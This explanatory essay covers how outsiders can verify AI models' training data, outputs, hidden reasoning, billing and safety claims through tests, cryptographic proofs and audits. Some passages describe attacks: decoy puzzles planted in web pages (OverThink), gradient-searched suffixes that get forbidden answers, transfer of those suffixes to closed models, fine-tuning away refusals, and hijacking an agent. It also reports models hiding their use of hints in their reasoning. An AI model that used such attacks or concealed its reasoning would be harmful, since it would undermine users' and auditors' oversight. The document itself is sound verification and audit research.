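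Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, work poorly on large language models. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several of them on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. Most scored barely above 0.5, the score for random guessing. A large model is usually trained on each text only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. Texts outside the training data also often resemble texts in it. For example, a model can easily predict a news story that wasn't in its training data if the story quotes a famous speech.

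A stronger way to test whether a model was trained on a particular text is to train many comparison models, some with the text and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to a billion parameters, and their tests still had an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings (0.5 is chance). An outsider couldn't afford to do this for a commercial model.

Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but many of them compared texts from different dates. For example, they used Wikipedia articles from before the model's training as members and later articles as non-members. A test can separate these because only the later ones mention recent events. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) that simple methods could outperform the published tests on eight datasets without consulting the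 model.

Anyone using membership inference as evidence has the same problem. The charity can't measure the test's false-positive rate, because it has no texts just like its advice guides that it knows the developer did not use. Nor can it use the better method, which is to train the same model many times without the guides and count how often the test still flags them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the usual tests therefore can't support an accusation that a developer trained on particular texts.

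The charity could establish a valid false positive rate if it prepared before the model was trained. It would generate 1,000 random codes, print one at the foot of its guides and keep the other 999 secret. After the model's release, it would compare the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model had not been trained on the guides, the printed code would have the lowest loss only one time in 1,000, by chance. The test also requires that the model has memorized the code and that its API reveals the probability of a given text, which closed models often don't provide.

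*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar method to exam questions. The test shuffles an exam's questions many times and checks whether the model predicts the published order unusually well. If the questions have no natural order, only a model trained on the file should do so. The false-positive rate is again known, but the test misses contamination if the developer shuffled the questions before training.

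A model may also repeat its training text word for word. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 passages, which they confirmed by finding the same text on the web. A long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because a model would almost never produce it by chance. But a developer may have used a passage even if outsiders fail to extract it.

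#### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests whether a developer trained on a whole collection of texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combines several weak membership tests and compares the suspect collection with similar texts that the developer can't have used.

Suppose training on a text lowers its loss by a tenth of the normal variation (one standard deviation) between texts. For one text, this is almost useless and separates members from non-members with a score of only about 0.53. With 1,000 texts in each group, the difference between the averages, measured in standard errors, is

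0.1 × √(1,000 / 2) ≈ 2.2

Chance alone would produce a difference that large in the expected direction only about one time in 80. Maini and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models, using parts of the Pile, a public dataset. The method distinguished the training parts from the held-out parts for every source they tried, with no false positives.

The method assumes that the two groups differ only in whether the developer trained on them. This was true in the experiment because the Pile's creators had split each source at random. The charity has no such split. It could compare its published guides with unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually rougher and harder to predict. If that difference alone raised the model's loss on the drafts by a tenth of a standard deviation, the charity would get the same 2.2 even if the developer had never trained on the guides. The method also needs the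 model's probabilities, so it doesn't work on an API that returns only text.

### Proofs of training

Developers could keep records that let others check their training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls such a record a training transcript. It includes the training data in the order they were used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

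Repeating the entire training would cost as much as the original, so the verifier makes cheaper checks:

1. It repeats the training between a few pairs of checkpoints and compares the results, allowing for rounding differences.
2. It checks that the starting weights and the order of the data follow from a random seed that the developer couldn't choose freely. This makes it harder to construct a false history that leads to the same final weights.
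3. It tests what each checkpoint remembers. A model predicts text it has just read slightly better than similar text it hasn't, and this advantage fades with further training. If a checkpoint has no advantage on the data listed just before it, the developer may have trained on something else.

In experiments on small language models, these checks caught many kinds of forged transcript, including all the published attacks on earlier schemes. The method is weaker against small additions. If a developer hides poisoned documents in one of 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the verifier repeats 30 of them, it has a 3% chance of including the poisoned one. The third check won't help much, because the listed data really were used. The verifier must also see the data and the checkpoints, so the developer has to trust it with both.

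A zero-knowledge proof could remove that need for trust, but proving every step of training is extremely slow. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the costs of earlier systems alongside their own:

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 600 seconds | The training |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image classifier | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per training step | The training |
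| Confidential-DPproof | Logistic regression | 41,000 | 100 hours | That training followed a privacy rule |
| zkLLMPoT | Four language models | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | The model's score on a given text |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 100,000 training steps would take nearly three years for a model with about 10 million parameters, a thousandth as many as a 10-billion-parameter language model.

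zkLLMPoT is much faster because it proves something else, despite its name (PoT stands for "proof of training"). The auditor and the developer first agree on what to measure, such as the loss. The developer publishes a commitment to the finished weights. Only then does the auditor choose the text, and the developer proves what score the committed weights get on it. The proof leaves out the training data and the training steps altogether. Liang and colleagues write that it shouldn't be read as a guarantee of the model's provenance.

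This order does help against contamination if the auditor writes new questions after the commitment, because the developer can't have trained the committed weights on them. It doesn't help with questions from an old public exam, which the model may have seen before the commitment. The auditor can also ask for the loss on one suspect text. Closed APIs often withhold this figure, and here the auditor could be sure it was correct. But even a correct loss is weak evidence that the text was in the training data, and the false-positive rate is still unknown.

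The reported times are for 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, on one NVIDIA A100 chip. Generating a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and checking a proof took less than half a second. The proofs for the smaller models were 17 to 20 mebibytes. The commitment, which the developer has to make only once, took another 138 to 206 seconds for those models. An audit of 1,000 such texts, proved one after another on one chip, would take about 36 hours for the 13-billion-parameter model.

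These figures are estimates rather than timings of complete proofs. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately on made-up numbers, used those measurements to estimate the times for some other operations, and added up the times for each model. Their proofs also apply to a version of the model that uses whole numbers, so the certified score may differ slightly from that of the model customers use.

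### Searching published data

When the developer publishes the data, most of this effort is unnecessary. OLMoTrace, a tool from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, compares an answer from one of its OLMo models with everything the model read in training. For the largest model at the tool's launch in 2025, that was about 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. OLMoTrace works like this:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data. An index of the data, sorted somewhat like a dictionary, makes this fast.
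2. It keeps the stretches made of the least common words, so that phrases like "on the other hand" don't fill the results.
3. It retrieves the documents that contain them, and shows first those most relevant to the question and answer.

If an OLMo model told the tenant "two months", the charity could search the training data in a few seconds for documents with the same wording, then check whether they were about the right country. It could also search the published data for its own guides. A search gives a definite answer about exact text, which largely avoids the problem of false positives.

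An OLMoTrace match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same fact from other documents. OLMoTrace also misses paraphrases. Users have to trust Ai2's claim that it published all the data it used. A training transcript could support that claim, and the verifier wouldn't have to keep the data secret because they are already public.

### Reasons for secrecy and inspection by a trusted party

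Developers give commercial and security reasons for withholding their data. Anthropic said the information for 27 of the Index's 100 indicators was proprietary, according to Wan and colleagues. Google cited trade secrets and argued that details about its data could help attackers poison it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits are another incentive to withhold data, since a list of sources would help people sue. Some data also contains personal information that a developer shouldn't publish.

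Developers have a real commercial reason for secrecy, because choosing and cleaning data takes skill that competitors would like to copy. The argument that disclosure would help attackers poison the data is weaker. A list of crawled sites would help them choose targets, but anyone can already guess that developers train on Wikipedia and popular forums. Secrecy also stops outside researchers from finding poisoned data that is already in the training set. Fear of lawsuits explains why developers don't disclose their data, but it's a poor reason to allow their silence, because the EU's rule is meant partly to help the people who might sue.

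A developer can protect most of these secrets by letting a trusted party inspect the data. Courts have already forced developers to give similar access. In the news publishers' copyright case against OpenAI, the publishers' experts searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' work, so an inspector is better off on a system that the developer doesn't control. In another case, authors obtained evidence from Anthropic that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, which no test of Claude's answers had established. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

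Routine inspection wouldn't need a lawsuit. The developer would publish a commitment to its training data when it releases a model and give an inspector access to the data. The charity could then ask whether its guides were included and get a yes or no, without learning anything about the rest of the data. The inspector could also search for exam questions and measure how much Scottish law the data contain. The inspector would also need the training transcript to be sure that the developer hadn't left out embarrassing data.

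## Outputs that are hard to check

Even with a full inspection of the training data and proof that the right model ran, the tenant wouldn't know whether "two months" is correct. Somebody has to check the answer itself, and how much work that takes depends more on the kind of answer than on which model wrote it.

### Producing an answer and checking it

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone with a pocket calculator can confirm in seconds that 8,081 × 7,919 = 63,993,439, but most people would need hours to find those two factors from the product. Much of what people ask chatbots for is harder to check than to produce. A model can write a page of legal advice in seconds, but a lawyer may need an hour to check it.

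This table runs roughly from the cheapest output to check to the most expensive.

| Output | How to check it | What a passed check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | A program checks every step | The formal statement may not say what people meant |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Inputs that no test covers |
| Fact with a citation | Open the source and read it | The source may be wrong or out of date |
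| Diagnosis | More medical tests, a second doctor, or time | A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway |
| Forecast | Wait, then compare many forecasts with events | The forecaster may do worse when conditions change |

Code tests are easy to run but cover few of the possible cases. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years. So a program that calculates when a tenant's notice ends may pass twenty tests and still fail on 29 February.

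A single forecast is almost impossible to check. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been good. The formula for comparing two sets of answers also applies here. It takes about 136 forecasts with known outcomes to tell whether events the model rates at 70% happen 70% of the time rather than 60%, and the provider may replace the model before those outcomes are known.

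A customer can check a Lean proof without trusting the provider, and the proof is equally good whichever model wrote it. A diagnosis or a forecast is harder to check, and the model's reputation may be most of the evidence a customer has that it is right. It therefore matters a lot whether the answer really came from the named model.

### A proof about fluids

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about a century of work for a single agent. The proof shows that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

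Readers don't have to follow that century of work, because a computer checked the proof. In a system such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language, and a small program checks whether each step follows from the ones before. The program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. If someone formalizes "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" but leaves out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, the theorem becomes trivial and the program still accepts its proof. A subtler mistake can come from subtraction. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the counting numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different in Lean.

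The wording also matters for the fluid equations. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force, which also has a computer-checkable version. A headline could describe both results as "fluid equations can blow up", and readers could tell that they are different theorems only from the formal statements. A proof checker also can't establish where the ideas came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work.

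### Answers about news and voting

Most questions have no formal statement, so people have to grade the answers. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade 2,709 answers to news questions in 14 languages. Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers* reports that the study used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the EBU and BBC report, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The most common problem, found in 31% of answers, was sourcing, such as a missing citation or a claim credited to the wrong outlet. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 20% of answers had major factual errors.

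So more than half of the answers in the 45% had no major factual error. The graders also worked for news organizations, which have a stake in how chatbots credit them. The EBU (2025) says the problem isn't tied to any one assistant, but in its own figures Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while each of the others had one in fewer than 25%.

Two tests from 2026 looked at questions about voting in the United States. These questions have definite answers, but States United's *AI and Elections* points out that the rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local areas, and that details change with every election.

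*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) shows how much work grading takes. In June, the team at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested six models on 150 questions about ten states. Before grading, it had to write a full answer to each question using official sources. Another model then looked for possible mistakes in the 1,800 chatbot answers, which were in English and Spanish. Seven analysts graded the answers by hand, and the team graded 300 of them a second time.

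In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were out of date and 6% were wrong. The share that were accurate and complete ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two of Muse Spark's answers gave the wrong date for Election Day. In Spanish, 55% of all answers were accurate and complete. The researchers chose states with recent or disputed changes to their rules, so these rates are probably worse than the national average. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

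The second test, by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, was much larger. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services, on voting rules and on candidates in 63 close races. Checking each answer for three minutes would take one person nearly four years of full-time work. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in an October sample were wrong or out of date. That is close to the 12% in the June test. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

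NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) included replies from two companies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test says it got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable. De la Fuente and colleagues give the same warning about their own test, in which they reached five of the six models through APIs. Outsiders can't see how the app and the API differ, so they can only repeat the test in both, as the nonprofit says it did.

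The headline figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI, in which 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The figure with the narrowest definition of failure is the most useful for deciding whether to rely on a deadline a chatbot gives.

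NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed less often than search engine results did. In the June voting test, no more than 4% of any model's answers agreed with misleading claims. Well-known false claims may be easier for a model to handle because many articles debunk them, whereas a county's new deadline may appear on only one page.

### Citations that don't support the claim

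A citation makes an answer easier to check only if the page exists and supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether the pages exist. The researchers tried to open the web addresses that ten models and research tools cited, and between 5% and 18% didn't work. They then looked for the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and concluded that the model had probably made up any address with no archived copy. These were 3% to 13% of all the addresses.

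Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research tool had the highest rate of citing web addresses that probably never existed, 13.3%. It cited about 113 addresses per report, so an average report had about 15 of these, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

Newer models rarely cite dead links, but many of their links don't support what they say. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, a study from the consulting firm PwC, had 14 models write research reports with web searches. Software opened each cited page, and another model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. These are the results for five of the models:

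| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always look right to a reader who clicks on a few of them, but only about half of the claims they are meant to support appear on the linked pages.

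The models' citations were less reliable when they searched more. When the researchers allowed two searches or other tool calls, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. At 150 calls, the figures fell to 17% and 58%. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts from different pages when they have too many to combine. A long report with a hundred links may therefore deserve less trust than a short one.

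The method probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences that the citation may not have been for. The judge also failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or if the judge was unsure. An unsupported claim can still be true, but the reader then has to look for evidence elsewhere.

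*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that chatbot answers combine information from cited pages, uncited search results, and the model's training. Readers can't tell which of these a given claim came from. In the June voting test, the kinds of sources a model cited had no clear relationship to its accuracy, so links to government sites are weak evidence that an answer is right.

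### Hidden reasoning

Closed providers withhold some information that would help users find mistakes. If a model adds up a tenant's rent arrears wrongly, its reasoning might show which month it left out. But the big closed providers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, or nothing.

Even the full text of a model's reasoning would not be a reliable record of how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found that models often used a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. Written reasoning still helps a reader check an argument or a sum, because the reader can test the steps without knowing whether the model relied on them.

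A hidden instruction to keep answers short, like the one Anthropic briefly gave Claude Code, could make the model leave out an exception that matters to a particular tenant. The charity would see that the exception was missing but couldn't tell whether the model lacked the information or had omitted it for brevity. The charity therefore wouldn't know whether to add a legal source or ask for longer answers.

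Customers also pay for the reasoning they can't see. Suppose an answer has 100 visible tokens and took 2,000 hidden ones. If the provider reports 3,000 hidden tokens, the bill for output rises by 48% for the same answer. Nobody has shown that a major provider does this, but Zhou and colleagues note that even statistical tests on an API's answers can't rule it out.

#### CoIn's token count

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a way to check the count without revealing the reasoning. It needs an independent auditor and relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. It works like this:

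1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks of, say, 512 tokens.
2. It computes an embedding for each token and one for each block, with an embedding model that the auditor chose. A token's fingerprint is its own embedding joined to its block's.
3. It hashes the fingerprints, combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, and sends the auditor the root, which commits it to the whole record.
4. A customer who doubts a bill picks some blocks at random, 30% of them by default, and a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider reveals those fingerprints and the hashes that the auditor needs to recompute the root.
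5. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block has anything to do with the answer.
6. If the results look wrong, the customer picks another block. If the audit still hasn't passed when the blocks run out, the auditor flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the reasoning itself.

Step 4 catches a provider that reports more tokens than the model generated, because the provider has no fingerprints for the extra tokens. Step 5 is meant to catch a provider that pads the record with junk, such as random words or reasoning copied from other questions.

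CoIn's best version detected 94.7% of padded records on average when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one. When 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1%. If each audit independently had that 40.1% chance, auditing five answers would catch the provider at least once 92% of the time. But honest records sometimes fail too. The network that compares blocks with answers misclassified about 12% of genuine blocks, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends. An honest provider that fails an audit may have to reveal the reasoning it wanted to protect.

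CoIn also depends on the provider to compute the fingerprints, build the tree and respond to the auditor. It would probably pass a provider that set its model to think for longer than the question needs, since the extra tokens would be real and on topic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead estimates how many reasoning tokens there should have been. An estimate could show that a bill is unusually high, but not why.

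Even an accurate count of hidden reasoning can include work the customer didn't need. Zhou and colleagues describe an attack called OverThink, in which someone plants decoy puzzles in a web page that a model will read. The model works on the puzzles in its hidden reasoning and then gives its normal answer. In one set of tests, this slowed the model by up to 46 times. The customer would be billed correctly and would see nothing unusual except the size of the bill.

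### Making answers cheaper to check

#### Links to exact passages

When an answer links to a whole web page, the reader has to search for the relevant sentence. Onweller and colleagues mention a feature of Anthropic's API that marks exactly which characters in a source document an answer relies on. This could let the reader check two lines instead of a long guide, and it makes unsupported claims much easier to spot.

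But the passage may be out of date. In the June voting test, a fifth of the English answers from DeepSeek's model relied on past elections. Linking such an answer to the exact sentence on a county's 2024 page would have made it look better supported, but it would still have been wrong. A date next to the passage would help.

Software can check whether links work. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each address and let them correct their answers, the share of dead links fell below 1%. A smaller model used the same tool badly and kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

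For some questions, a provider can show a trusted answer instead of generating one. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) says the company will display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when Americans ask about registration or polling places. That leaves one database to check instead of millions of separate answers.

#### Formal checking

Formal checking gives the strongest guarantee. It works for programs as well as theorems, but not for forecasts, which have no formal rule to be checked against. Someone could write the rules on notice periods in a formal language and have a computer prove that the charity's calculator follows them for every possible date, including 29 February. A person would still have to translate the statute, decide what a vague phrase such as "reasonable time" means, and update the translation when the law changes. This could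 be worth doing for a calculation that thousands of tenants use, but hardly for a single question.

#### Second models as checkers

A second model can check answers far faster than a person. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 14% of the time, about the rate in the October voting test, and a second model catches 90% of the errors. Then 1.4% of answers would be wrong and unnoticed. But if both models rely on the same outdated page, the second may catch only half the errors, and 7% of answers would be wrong and unnoticed.

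Models do share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong in one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Onweller and colleagues write that models used as judges tend to favor longer answers and their own writing. Choosing a checker from another developer therefore helps, and giving it a different source, such as the statute itself, probably helps more.

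When a model grades answers, people still have to check its grades. De la Fuente and colleagues used a model to grade 600 answers to misleading questions. Analysts reviewed 5% of the grades, or about 30, and rated the model between 92% and 100% accurate. That is encouraging, but 30 cases are too few to find a rare kind of mistake.

#### Human review

An expert can notice things that automatic checks don't cover, such as a tenant asking the wrong question. But if an adviser at the charity has to research every answer from scratch, the chatbot saves little time. The adviser could instead check every answer that states a deadline, plus a random sample of the rest.

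If the adviser checks 50 answers and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The result also applies only until the provider next changes the model or its settings, and the charity may not notice the change.

### Watermarks and signed provenance

Some tools that people suggest for building trust in AI output, such as watermarks, show only where the output came from. In a common watermark design for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favors one half. Ordinary text would have about 100 favored words in every 200, and the chance of it having 140 or more is less than one in 10 million. This test needs far more text than the tenant's "two months".

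Watermarks can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues describe research in which attackers learned enough from API queries alone to remove some watermarks or forge them on other text. A forged watermark could make a lie written by a person look like the output of a particular company's model.

Under the C2PA provenance standard, a camera or program attaches a signed record to a file, stating what made the file and how it was edited. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) says that OpenAI uses C2PA and Google's SynthID watermark for images but has no equivalent for chatbot text. A signed record is harder to forge than a watermark but easier to lose, because a screenshot or a copied paragraph doesn't include it.

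Watermarks and signatures can help a newspaper find out whether a photo came from an image generator, or help a developer keep AI text out of its training data. But they don't show whether the content is correct. An AI model's answer about a tenant's notice period can be wrong even if it has a valid watermark, and a correct answer typed by a person has no watermark. If the local council signs its own page on notice periods, the tenant can be confident that the council published it, but still has to check whether the council has updated it since the law changed.

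## Independent audits and the access they need

The housing charity can look up a notice period, but it can't check a developer's claim that a model refuses to help build weapons, or that managers followed the company's own safety rules before a release. The evidence for those claims is inside the company. An independent auditor can examine it on behalf of outsiders.

An audit's value depends on who picks and pays the auditor, which claim the auditor tests, what access the auditor gets, and who sees the result.

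| Examination | Who chose and paid | Claim tested | Access | Who saw the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government institutes test ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI agreed to the tests; governments paid their own staff | That attackers can't hijack the product or get past its biology filters | Early access and, for the biology tests, versions with safeguards removed | OpenAI, with a summary for the public |
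| The nonprofit METR studies Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic agreed; METR took no payment | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | The public got the conclusions but not most of the key evidence |
| A researcher with an ordinary account | The researcher | Anything visible from outside | The same as any customer | Anyone |

How auditors are paid matters because they want to keep their clients. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, it paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing its books and $27 million for consulting. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that AI auditors shouldn't depend on a few large clients.

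Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders so far mostly measure what models can do and seldom verify companies' claims, partly because those claims are too vague to verify.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divide access into four kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal |
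|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own prompts | Examples of failure |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as word probabilities | The same, with fewer attempts |
| White-box | Weights, all internal values, and permission to train the model further | Hidden abilities, rare failures and some of their causes |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and results of internal tests | Shortcuts in development, and whether the company followed its own rules |

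A black-box auditor can find failures but can't show that there are none. If 3,000 typical questions produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million such questions a day would give 10,000 dangerous answers.

White-box access makes the search for failures much faster. Suppose an auditor wants to find 20 tokens that will make a model answer a forbidden question when they are added to the end of it. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are two million ways to change one of the 20. An auditor with black-box access has to try the changes one at a time, but an auditor with the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates in a single pass how much each change would help. The auditor then tries the most promising changes and repeats the process.

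Outsiders can get some of the benefits of white-box access by using open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a white-box search on an open model and pasting the result into the closed one. But an attack's failure to transfer is only weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

Fine-tuning lets an auditor look for abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. A model may still have the knowledge to explain how to make a poison, but refuse because its developer trained it to. Researchers have undone such training by fine-tuning on a few examples. If a thief could do the same with stolen weights, the model's refusals are weak evidence that it is safe.

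Access to a model's internal values can also help show that the model doesn't behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting its answers to their politics. Comparing answers can reveal cases where it does, but finding that nothing inside the model distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence that it doesn't. The auditor could still miss such a distinction, because the tools for reading internal values are imperfect.

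Auditors can't find some problems by examining the model. If a company's test report leaves out the three worst results, only its internal records will show the omission. An auditor who knows which tests the company ran can also use the available time to run different ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. Documents describe what a company meant to build, while the model's answers show what it does. Black-box access also carries less risk of leaks. These points are compatible with those of Casper and colleagues, since an auditor with white-box access can also query the model. An auditor who gets documents and interviews but can't query the model lacks important evidence.

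### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how far to rely on an audit's conclusion.

| Level | Time and main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
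| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions and a few internal documents | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; grey-box access, safety records and interviews across the company | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
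| AAL-3 | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

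Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose guesses. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for general-purpose models less than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-4 is for cases where a company or government has the means and a strong reason to cheat, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which launched in January 2026, the same month as the proposal. AVERI works on standards and policy for audits but doesn't sell them. Some of the proposal's other contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that would get more business if audits became common. That is a reason to scrutinize the recommendations, though people who have tried auditing also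 know best where it fails.

When the proposal came out, the best outside assessments reached only AAL-1, and most evaluators had no more access than ordinary customers. Even in the deepest pilots that Brundage and colleagues knew of, evaluators tested models through an API and saw some private documents, the models' reasoning and versions without safety training. They also had one staff interview and written assurances from the company. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

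### Government tests before release

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the testing before release. They study whether new models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether the models' safeguards work. Developers take part voluntarily.

These tests have led to repairs. In 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a way to hijack the agent could take over the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. For that work, OpenAI gave the testers a version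 of the model without safety training, details of unreleased safeguards and the ability to turn individual safeguards off. This access let them find out which layer of safeguards had failed, while a black-box tester would have had to guess.

Anthropic extended its cooperation with the US government in June 2026, when it was getting its suspended models back online. Anthropic made four commitments:

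- It will give government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant misuse and ways around its safeguards, and share new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
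- It will work with the government and other companies toward a shared voluntary standard.

These are promises to the government, not the public. They set no minimum testing period and don't require anyone to stop a release after a bad result or to publish the findings. The charity would benefit if the testers found a flaw and Anthropic fixed it, but it might never learn about the flaw or the fix.

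### METR inside Anthropic

METR, which measures the abilities and risks of advanced models, carried out one of the best-documented private assessments of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

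METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

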